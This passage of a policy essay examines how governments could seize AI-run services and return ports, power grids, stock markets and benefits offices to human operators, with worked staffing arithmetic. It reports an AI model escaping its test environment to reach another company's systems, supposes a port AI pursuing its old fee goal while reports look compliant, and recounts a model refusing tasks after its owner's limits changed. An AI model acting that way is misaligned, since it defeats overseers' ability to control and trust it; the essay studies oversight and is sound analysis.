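Even the weights may be hard to get, because many AI-run entities would never have had them. Businesses commonly pay the developer or a cloud company for access to the most advanced models over the internet. A state that took over such a business would inherit a contract that the supplier might choose, or be forced, to end. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses stopping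 mid-task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. A ministry that had just reclaimed a port running on that model would have lost the port's operator for more than two weeks.

The US government has tried to protect itself against suppliers that withdraw. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump promised a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". An analysis from Fudan University quotes a clause meant to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that hosts a model can switch it off, so the government would probably need to control its own copy to fully meet this standard.

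Other governments could write something similar into their contracts. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests that states that support AI companies with public money should ask for continuity obligations and escrow in return. Under escrow, a third party keeps essential parts of the system and releases them if agreed conditions are met.

A simpler source is an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a download site can close. The US government was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. But if the port company had trained its copy further on years of port work, downloading the original would not recover that training.

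A state can buy much of the computing power it needs, at least for running a model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked processors for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-processor cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per processor. At that price, 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A port would need more processors for a backup site and for running many copies at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a whole country would need tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run models for its government and critical infrastructure on machines it controls.

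Several governments are buying this capacity. Britain's public computing power for AI grew roughly tenfold in the year after January 2025, and the government has committed £2 billion to expanding it by 2030. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, though it has to import the processors. Britain's main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about five megawatts, while companies train their leading models on clusters that draw 25 to 35 times as much. Britain could therefore run an inherited model but would struggle to train a successor as good as the newest private ones. Researchers share many public supercomputers, so a port could rely on one only if somebody reserved part of it for the port day and night.

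The state also needs live data, because the model's weights contain nothing about today's ships. The AI gets that information from customs, weather services, banks and shipping lines, and from notes it keeps as it works. One note might record that a damaged crane must not lift more than 20 tonnes. If the state copied the model but lost the notes, the AI could overload the crane.

Woodward and Rogoyski think national control over operational data would cost little, since it mostly takes laws and institutions. That seems right for data on the company's own computers, but foreign shipping lines and banks might still stop sending their data. Parliament kept the East India Company's contracts in force in 1858, but a modern statute can't easily bind a supplier in another country.

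Credentials are the passwords, digital keys and certificates that let the AI open gates, move cranes and pay suppliers. The new owner has to change them to keep the old owner out, but changing them all at once could lock out the AI as well. Staff therefore need a complete list before they start, but after ten years of automated operation, the AI may have opened hundreds of accounts that no person has listed.

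It helps if each credential gives access only to what a particular task requires and staff can withdraw it at any time. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments make such controls a core part of national cyber security, and point out that any organisation can use them without owning an advanced model. They made this recommendation in August 2026, which suggests that many governments had not yet fully adopted the controls.

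Keeping the old model makes the surrounding software easier to handle, because the two already work together. The Pentagon lost this advantage when it replaced Claude. But the state would still need that software's source code and the right to change it, which may belong to another company. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the United States government uses models through contractors and system integrators. A state that owned a port and the model's weights could still have to ask a contractor to correct the program that connects the model to the cranes.

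Staffing is probably the hardest part of taking over an AI system. The best AI researchers can earn 50 times as much as good ones, according to jhallard, and many are rich enough to leave whenever they like. In the imagined takeover of Anthropic, employees first stop working late and start writing more formal messages. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their colleagues lose time taking over unfamiliar systems. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that a nationalised laboratory in China might have plenty of state computing power and still fall behind because its best researchers had left.

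This is a serious objection to taking over a company that develops the most advanced models, but a weaker one to reclaiming a port, because running a port doesn't require inventing anything. The port needs engineers who can repair software, test the system after a change, and adapt a model with some further training. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model at less than $10 million, and most countries with national AI programmes already work this way. They estimate that a country would spend tens of millions of dollars a year on independent testing and on training people to operate such systems. In the June memorandum, the White House promised to work with companies and universities to find the best technical talent, but that promise does not by itself provide the staff to run a system overnight.

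AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard thinks this could eventually make the companies easier for governments to control. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, while one with 15 executives supervising automated research would be more like the defence contractors that governments have managed for decades. But a state that took over such a company would find fewer people there who could explain how the system worked.

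### The 2026 debate on public ownership

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government take half the shares in the big AI companies. Officials in the Trump administration had discussed voluntary share transfers with some of the same companies. Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that it was still unclear how a government shareholder would use its influence. Shares would give the state dividends and perhaps board seats, but they would not supply it with engineers.

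The idea of going further was no longer confined to the left. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said he had been telling other technology bosses for six months that they were going to be nationalised (Fortune, 2026). On 30 October, Ackerman called for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* because he considers AI too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders describe in more detail how public ownership would work. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose that the US government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and split each in two. A public body resembling the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional supervision. Separate organisations would run the computers like water or electricity utilities,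 with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and regulated charges. As evidence that governments can do this, Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and national supercomputing centres that already let the public run AI models.

The split makes sense for a state that mainly wants to keep a service going, because running a finished model takes different skills from developing the next one. One drawback is that the utilities would have to keep telling the laboratory how customers use the models, because AI companies train the next generation on that information, as jhallard explains.

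The plan for staff is less convincing. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. That might work if investors had abandoned the whole industry, because researchers would then have few better offers, much as the Company's officials did in 1858. If only one company had failed, its competitors would hire the people they wanted and leave the government with the rest.

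The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects public ownership in any form. It expects officials to make technical and business decisions for political reasons, and cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. It argues that bureaucracies are good at preserving existing structures and procedures, so publicly owned AI would stagnate. It also fears that a government that owned AI companies would control the information people get from their models.

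The warning about stagnation matters less for a reclaimed port, because preserving existing procedures is most of what the port needs in its first year. Censorship is also a much smaller danger in a system that allocates berths than in a chatbot. The steel plant example is harder to answer. A minister who wanted to keep an unprofitable terminal open could tell the AI to do so, whereas experienced managers might have objected or asked for the order in writing. The Secretary of State had to record his reasons for overruling the Council of India, and a government could similarly require anyone who changes the AI's instructions to publish the change and the reason for it.

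The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) uses the East India Company to argue against government stakes in AI companies. Adam Smith thought it absurd that the Company's merchants treated governing India as a sideline. The institute, which also favours free markets, sees a similar confusion of roles when a government regulates, funds and partly owns an AI company. It argues that managers would try to please their most powerful shareholder instead of their customers, and that nobody could be sure officials were applying the rules fairly.

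This is a good argument against partial stakes, the institute's main target, but it is weaker against a complete takeover, which makes one body solely responsible. In India, a complete takeover made it clearer whom to blame for the Orissa famine but did not prevent the famine. For partial stakes, Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund, with limited or no votes, away from the ministries that regulate or use AI. The fund would reduce the conflict of interest, but a shareholder that stays out of the business does not learn how to run it.

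Some support for public control has come from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His remark partly answers those who think only private companies should develop the technology, but it doesn't address the objection that officials would direct it badly.

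### Could officials tell whether the AI was following their aims?

Custody of a model and the right to decide how people use it matter more than formal ownership, as The Cairo Review argues. A complete takeover would give officials both. They could then easily give the system orders in ordinary language. For example, a minister could order that ships carrying food go first. Checking whether the AI had understood the order as the minister meant it would be much harder.

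The old owner's aims can remain in the written instructions, the surrounding software and the model's training. Suppose the port company trained its model to earn as much as possible from fees. When the ministry tells it to put food first, the AI moves food ships to the front of the queue but still makes fishing boats wait longest because they pay least. The ministry's weekly report shows food ships docking promptly. A former harbour master would ask why the fishing boats were missing the morning market, but officials who had never worked in a port might not know to ask.

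The model might also refuse some of the new owner's instructions. In jhallard's scenario, Claude declines some military tasks even after Anthropic's contractual limits no longer apply, because its training leads it to refuse them. The government then has to compel the company's researchers to retrain it. Officials would notice an open refusal, but they could easily fail to notice if the model carried out a slightly different task from the one they intended.

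Even developers misjudge what their systems will do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had gone beyond what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, and reject the description in many news reports that the models had gone rogue. The models were pursuing the objective they had been given, and nobody had reliably enforced limits on how they pursued it.

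OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test, so we can't use the incident to estimate how often a port's AI would overstep its authority. But OpenAI's staff knew far more about their models than a transport ministry would. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right, officials have to decide what a machine may and may not do, but they don't have to guess at its motives.

They can set some of these limits without knowing anything about ports. For example, they can cap payments, block connections to outside systems and log every action. An alarm would then sound if the AI tried to send a million dollars to an unknown supplier, but not for what it did to the fishing boats, because none of that was forbidden.

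Looking inside the model might help a little. Anthropic has announced a method for translating a model's internal calculations into ordinary language, which could reveal why it behaves unexpectedly. Lawfare notes that this takes vast amounts of computing power, but a ministry could perhaps examine a sample of decisions. The sample might show that the AI was still giving weight to fees. Officials would then have to judge how much weight was too much, since a port has to cover its costs.

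According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum requires the AI systems that national security agencies use to be "robust, steerable, controllable". An official can check that a system is steerable by changing an instruction and seeing if its behaviour changes, but deciding what to instruct it to do requires someone who understands the work.

### Using a second AI or outside evaluators

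A ministry that lacked this understanding could use another company's model to check the port AI's decisions. If the port AI made 1,000 decisions a day and the second model reached a different result on 20 of them, people would have 20 to examine. The second model might also find the fishing boats if someone had instructed it to look for customers who were waiting longer than before.

But models from different companies learn from much of the same material and may share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who trained and worked separately. When the models disagree, somebody still has to decide which is right, and a confident explanation from each would not help an official who knew little about ports.

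Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing judgement. Governments can already test models quickly for certain dangers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyber attacks. Under an executive order from June, American developers can also voluntarily give the government access to new models before release. These tests help a ministry judge whether a model could do serious harm, but not whether it is running a particular port well.

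For that, the evaluators need to understand how ports work. They could come from ports in other countries or from competing ports, if people still run those ports. If AI runs them too, the ministry will have trouble finding anyone whose opinion doesn't come from a similar system.

The ministry still depends on others, now the checker's supplier or the evaluators, but losing them would be less serious than losing the only operator, which would stop the ships. If an evaluator leaves, the port keeps working while the ministry looks for another one.

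Having several suppliers would help the ministry little if one event could remove them all. For example, a single American export order could cut off two American models on the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight model that can run within the country. They also want organisations to regularly practise switching between them.

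The objection is stronger when it concerns judgement. A ministry can hire people to do all its testing, but it still has to choose them, decide what they should test, and act when they report a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations describes even the US national security agencies as "no longer in control of the core technology" and trying to manage their dependence on the companies that control it. A transport ministry in a small country would have much less influence over its suppliers and probably nobody who could tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

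Keeping a few people who still do the work could make a large difference to the state's capacity. In a port with ten berths, the ministry could leave one to human schedulers and use the AI only to check their plans. That berth would probably handle fewer ships and cost more to run. But its schedulers would deal with tides, late arrivals and angry captains every day, hear from the fishermen, and be able to compare the AI's decisions at the other nine berths with their own.

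## Returning a power grid, a market and a benefits office to human operators

Several researchers doubt that a state could return a function to human operators once it had relied on AI for long enough. If they are right, keeping a few human schedulers at a port would only delay the loss, because their cost would be harder to justify every year. The argument is about society as a whole, but it is stronger for some functions than for others, because people can do some work slowly without much harm, while other work is useless unless done immediately.

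### Why delegation might become irreversible

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI do better than those that don't, so the others have to follow. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, sometimes before it can do them, which gives employers another reason to automate. Officials then need more AI to check the AI they already have. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who want human operators back.

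*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls "irreversible entanglement". AI-managed businesses set a pace that only more AI can match. Eventually nobody can separate infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. The paper compares this to the power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm. But countries have often changed who runs their grid while the power stayed on, so the harm from shutting a system off is a poor guide to the harm from replacing its operator.

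"Irreversible" can mean that nobody can do the work, that the human version would be too poor for any government to accept, or that rivals who kept their AI would overtake a country that gave it up. Training can address a lack of skill, and a simpler service can make the return less expensive, but neither protects a country from its competitors. Returning one function to people would not refute Kulveit and colleagues' claim, which covers many functions at once. But if a state could not return even one, it is hard to see how it could return them all.

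*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to public administration. The theory studies what happens when someone delegates work to an agent who knows more about it than they do. The paper argues that as a government replaces its experts with AI, it loses the ability to take the work back. Early savings hide this loss, so the paper calls the process "failure by success".

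In a test of public reactions, 1,198 people in Britain each read three short stories, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. In some stories people did the work, in others AI did it better, and in others the AI also brought a risk such as dependency. The welfare story about dependency describes an AI system that approves simple applications within 24 hours, whereas officials usually took four to six weeks. The agency has laid off many of its officials. When the system makes systematic errors with self-employed applicants, nobody has the expertise to find the cause, and experts warn that going back to human assessment would be nearly impossible.

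On a scale from 1 to 7, people's feeling of having lost control averaged 4.14 after stories about human officials, about 4.5 after stories about the benefits of AI, and 5.43 after stories about both benefits and dependency. Trust in government rose from 3.21 to about 3.7 when people read only about the benefits, but fell to 2.7 when they also read about dependency. In the welfare stories alone, however, the fall in trust was small enough to be due to chance.

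The dependency stories also mentioned layoffs, errors and the risk of manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was to irreversibility. The experiment also didn't test whether a return to human operators is possible, because the researchers told participants that it wasn't. The results do suggest that a government attempting a return would have some public support. Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about one of the risks wanted the state to use less AI, although none of them faced the delays this might cause, such as a six-week wait for a payment.

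### A power grid

Running a grid involves decisions at very different speeds, and people have never made the fastest ones.

| Task | Time available | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a line after a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Automatic relays |
| Adjust power stations to small changes in demand | Seconds | Automatic control |
| Relieve an overloaded line | Usually up to half an hour | Operators, with software |
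| Choose which power stations will run tomorrow | Hours | Planners, with software |
| Restart the grid after a blackout | Hours or days | Operators and field crews |

A government that removed AI from a grid could keep the relays and automatic control, which engineers understood long before modern AI. People would have to make the slower decisions, as they mostly still do in 2026. Grid companies appear to use AI mainly to forecast demand and wind and solar output, and to help staff find information. In 2025, California's grid operator planned a trial of software that reads reports of equipment outages and does analysis that engineers had been doing by hand. Without such tools, control rooms would be slower and less well informed, but their staff would still know what to do.

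On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the computers of three regional power distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, the large switches that connect lines and substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies had to manage without their control computers. In one case they flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report outages.

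Staff went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. They restored all services within three to six hours, according to SANS, an organisation that trains security specialists. NDTV reported that the companies were still working under restrictions more than two months later, so the quick recovery did not mean that manual operation was as good as the automatic control they had lost.

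SANS also points out that a local grid does not lose power just because its control computers fail. Electricity keeps flowing through closed breakers until something changes, such as a line failing. A government that switched off an AI operator would therefore probably have some time to put people in place, and more time on a mild night than during a heatwave.

However, the Ukrainian crews were restoring local networks, and E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on the national power system as low. The crews had switches they could work by hand, knew which ones to close, and had recent experience of the network. SANS warns that companies that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large areas this way.

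Human operators also need to know what is happening in the system they run. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise how serious the problems on their network were. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that poor training had contributed, and in 2005 Congress provided for compulsory reliability standards.

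*Operations Personnel Training*, a standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires grid operators to list the tasks that keep the network reliable from minute to minute, review the list every year, and check that staff can do the tasks assigned to them. Companies responsible for the network's most critical limits must also train staff for emergencies on simulators. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved these rules in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014).

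Other standards cover restarting the grid. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires regional coordinators to train their operators in restoration every year and to keep the latest restoration plans in both their main and backup control rooms. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* requires a plan to identify the power stations that can start without outside electricity and the lines that will carry their power to the next stations. A government taking over a control room would want to find both the plan and somebody who had practised it.

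These rules would preserve much of what a state needs, but they depend on people doing the work. NERC requires companies to check each person's ability at a task only once, unless the task changes, so an operator could pass and then watch AI do it for ten years. If a company gave the task entirely to AI, it might have nobody left to check. A regulator could close both gaps by requiring enough people to pass each test every year with the AI switched off, whether people or AI normally do the task.

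A grid designed around AI would be harder to return to human operators than today's. Suppose an AI system controls two million home batteries and car chargers, adjusting each one every few seconds. Human operators could not do that by hand, but they could put the batteries on a fixed daily timetable, keep more power stations in reserve, and leave wider safety margins on the lines. Customers would pay for extra fuel, and some solar power would go to waste. Operators might have to cut power to some areas in turn during a cold spell, but most people would still have electricity most of the time.

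### A stock market

People cannot keep up with a modern stock exchange. Its computers can match a buyer with a seller in less than a thousandth of a second, and many of the traders are programs too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial markets might become too fast for people to take part in, and the fastest kinds of trading already are. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $440 million.

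People can decide in advance when trading should stop. In the United States, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent the market closes until the next day. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020. Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading in an important futures contract halted automatically for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price began to recover.

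Halts can also make a panic worse if officials choose the wrong limits. In January 2016 China introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. Because the limits were so close together, investors had good reason to sell before the second one. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator dropped the system. Officials can stop a market without acting quickly, but someone has to understand how traders will respond.

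A market run at human speed could replace continuous trading with periodic auctions. The exchange would collect orders for an hour or a day and then set the price at which the most shares would trade. Suppose that at £10 buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer 600, while at £11 buyers want 700 and sellers offer 700. The exchange would set the price at £11, and all 700 shares would trade at that price. A clerk could calculate the price with a spreadsheet, and being a millisecond faster than other traders would bring almost no advantage.

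From 1919 to 2015, a handful of London dealers set the world's reference price for gold by running an auction themselves. A chairman proposed a price, the others said how much they wanted to buy or sell, and he changed it until the amounts roughly balanced. Auctions run by people need supervision too. In 2014 Britain's financial regulator fined Barclays because one of its traders had manipulated the price.

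Settling trades on paper also limited how many a market could handle. In the second half of 1968, the New York Stock Exchange closed on most Wednesdays because brokers could not keep up with the paperwork for about 13 million shares a day. American exchanges now handle more than ten billion shares a day, and no government could hire enough clerks to settle that volume by hand.

A stock market returned to human operators can still use ordinary software to match orders and transfer shares, because the rules are simple enough and engineers can read and test the code. Most of the work that needs human judgement is behind the trading. Specialists must spot manipulation, decide how much security each trader has to deposit, and deal with any firm that can't pay, but they usually have hours to decide.

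Investors could no longer buy or sell whenever they wanted. A pension fund that wanted to limit its losses on bad news would have to wait for the next auction and might get a much worse price. Many investors would move their trading to foreign exchanges that still traded continuously. This competition fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues better than a lack of skill does, because a government could run the slower market quite easily but might not be able to keep investors in it.

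### Indiana takes back its benefits offices

Benefits offices have much more time. Under American federal rules, a state normally has 30 days to decide an application for food stamps, or seven if the household urgently needs food, and 45 days for most applications to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Indiana tried to automate this work and later took it back. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Governor Mitch Daniels had good reason to want a change, since the old system was slow and made many mistakes. The new system used an older kind of automation than today's AI. Applicants used a website or a call centre, clerks scanned their documents, and software assigned each task to whichever employee was free.

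About 1,500 state employees moved to IBM's main subcontractor, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS). State officials still made the final decision on each application, but families no longer had their own caseworker who knew their circumstances. If a pay slip went missing, the next employee saw an incomplete file and often could not tell that the applicant had already sent the slip twice.

The new system began in 12 counties in October 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties by May 2008. Applications piled up. Floods that summer and then the recession led more people to seek help, and IBM argued that this explained much of the delay. The Indiana Supreme Court later found that the company's failures, including repeated delays in processing applications, were a serious breach of the contract.

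In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that the combined error rate for food stamps rose from 5.9 per cent in 2006 to 19.4 per cent in 2008. Most of the increase came from wrongly refusing people. A common reason for refusal was "failure to cooperate", which could mean missing a call. Eubanks describes Omega Young of Evansville, who lost her Medicaid after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. Her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

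Daniels announced in October 2009 that he was cancelling the contract, and IBM's role ended that December. The state introduced what it called a hybrid system rather than going back to the old offices. The new system started in the south-west, around Evansville, and was extended region by region. Applicants could see someone in a local office again, and local teams took more responsibility for their cases. The state kept the website, the scanned documents and the call centres, and employed ACS directly.

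Of the five parts of operating capacity, Indiana therefore retained a good deal:

| Part | What the state still had or took over |
|---|---|
| People | Its own officials who made the final decisions, and ACS's staff, many of them former state employees |
| Procedures | Federal and state rules, and the old way of working in 33 counties |
| Records | The scanned documents and the state's own case database |
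| Equipment and supplies | Local offices, and computers and other equipment from IBM |
| Judgement | Caseworkers who knew what a reasonable decision looked like |

The 33 counties that never changed over were particularly useful because people there were still processing applications. The state could compare results and did not have to reconstruct the old job from memory. Officials had left these counties on the old system because the new one was going too badly to extend, not as a planned precaution.

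Indiana had to pay to keep IBM's equipment and subcontractors. The courts awarded IBM about $50 million, mostly in fees for handing over its subcontracts, but also ordered it to pay the state a larger sum in damages. Without the subcontracts, Indiana would have had to find another employer for the call center workers during a recession. State officials later reported shorter waits and fewer errors.

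Indiana shows that a state can recover a large public service from a failing contractor within a few years and keep the useful parts of the automation. But the contract lasted less than three years, and people did the work throughout. In the story that Wuttke and colleagues told their participants, the officials were gone before anyone noticed the errors. If AI had handled every application in Indiana for a decade, the state would have had no counties still using the old system to learn from.

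The benefits office would still have the law, so a new caseworker could check an income calculation against written rules and learn much of the job in months. Learning to judge confused or dishonest applications takes longer, but many organisations, including charities and insurance companies, employ people with similar experience. Benefits are therefore probably the easiest of the three functions for a state to staff again from scratch. The difficulty would be hiring enough people before applicants ran out of money.

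### How long would it take to rebuild a staff?

Control room operators take longer to train. Suppose a control room needs 200 qualified operators, and 40 people still know the job when the government takes it over. Five per cent of qualified staff leave each year. A training school runs a two-year course that can qualify 30 new operators a year.

For the first two years nobody graduates, so the 40 shrink to about 36. From then on, if S is the number of qualified operators and S′ is how fast that number is changing per year:

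S′ = 30 − 0.05S

With 36 operators, the centre gains 30 people a year and loses about two. Growth slows as the staff gets larger, because 5 per cent of a larger number is more people. Solving the equation gives the number of operators t years after the takeover:

S = 600 − 564e^(−0.05(t − 2))

The centre reaches its full staff of 200 experts after about 8.9 years. If 120 experts had remained at the start, this would still take about 6.1 years, which is longer than most governments stay in office.

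If no experts remained, the formula would give 10.1 years, little more than a year longer than with 40 experts. This can't be right, because the formula assumes that 30 people graduate every year even with nobody to teach them.

The school needs 60 students at a time to produce 30 graduates a year from a two-year course. If each experienced operator can teach three students, it needs 20 teachers. A control centre with 120 experienced operators would have 100 left to run the grid, but one with 40 would have only 20. The school could not open without any experienced operators, and with ten it could qualify only 15 people a year at first, even if all ten taught full-time and nobody ran the grid.

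Preventing this takes far fewer people. A group of 40 needs two new operators a year to replace those who leave, and a full staff of 200 needs ten. The operators would still need regular practice while AI did the job.

### AI tutors and simpler services

The same calculation shows what would help most after a takeover:

| Change | Starting with 40 experts | Starting with 120 experts |
|---|---|---|
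| None | 8.9 years | 6.1 years |
| The course takes one year instead of two | 7.8 years | 4.9 years |
| The school qualifies 60 people a year instead of 30 | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |
| A simpler service needs 120 operators instead of 200 | 5.2 years | Enough at once, falling to about 109 before the first graduates arrive |

An AI tutor could shorten the course, but it would help much more by letting each teacher take more students. If the tutor explained the theory and ran practice emergencies, one experienced operator might be able to supervise six students instead of three. The same 20 teachers could then produce 60 graduates a year. The Harvard physics experiment gives some reason for hope, though nobody has yet tested an AI tutor on rebuilding a whole profession.

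If no experts were left, an AI tutor might at least allow training to start, but the government would need a way to check what it taught. For a grid, engineers can build a simulator from the laws of physics. If a student follows the tutor's advice and the simulated network collapses, the advice was probably wrong. A benefits school could test the tutor's answers against the law and past appeal decisions. Neither check would catch everything. A simulator, for example, contains only the faults its designers thought of, so graduates should also spend time with human operators from another country, if any country still employs them.

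A simpler service would save almost as much time as doubling the number of graduates, and the government could begin planning it before the takeover. Egypt did something similar in 1956 when it ran fewer convoys through the Suez Canal for a few days. The aim is to remove the decisions that take the most skill or speed. For a damaged grid, E-ISAC and SANS recommend being able to run the system as separate "islands" while crews recover the missing equipment. A small island is easier to understand, but it can't draw power from its neighbours, so a power station failure is more likely to leave people without electricity.

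A benefits office could keep paying existing claimants without rechecking their incomes, and give new applicants a flat emergency payment. The United States did part of this during the Covid-19 pandemic. From March 2020, states received extra federal money if they kept almost everyone already on Medicaid enrolled, which spared their offices millions of decisions. When the arrangement ended three years later, states had to review everyone, and more than 20 million people lost coverage, many because of missing paperwork rather than a finding that they were ineligible. Simplifying a service can thus postpone difficult work, but the state must use that time to hire people to do it.

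The simpler service also has to be legal. A benefits official who must calculate each family's income can't just pay everyone the same amount, and an exchange that has promised continuous trading can't suddenly switch to two auctions a day. Legislators could approve emergency rules in advance that allow such changes. Staff could then practise running the simpler service for a week every year with the AI switched off, and find out how many people it needs.
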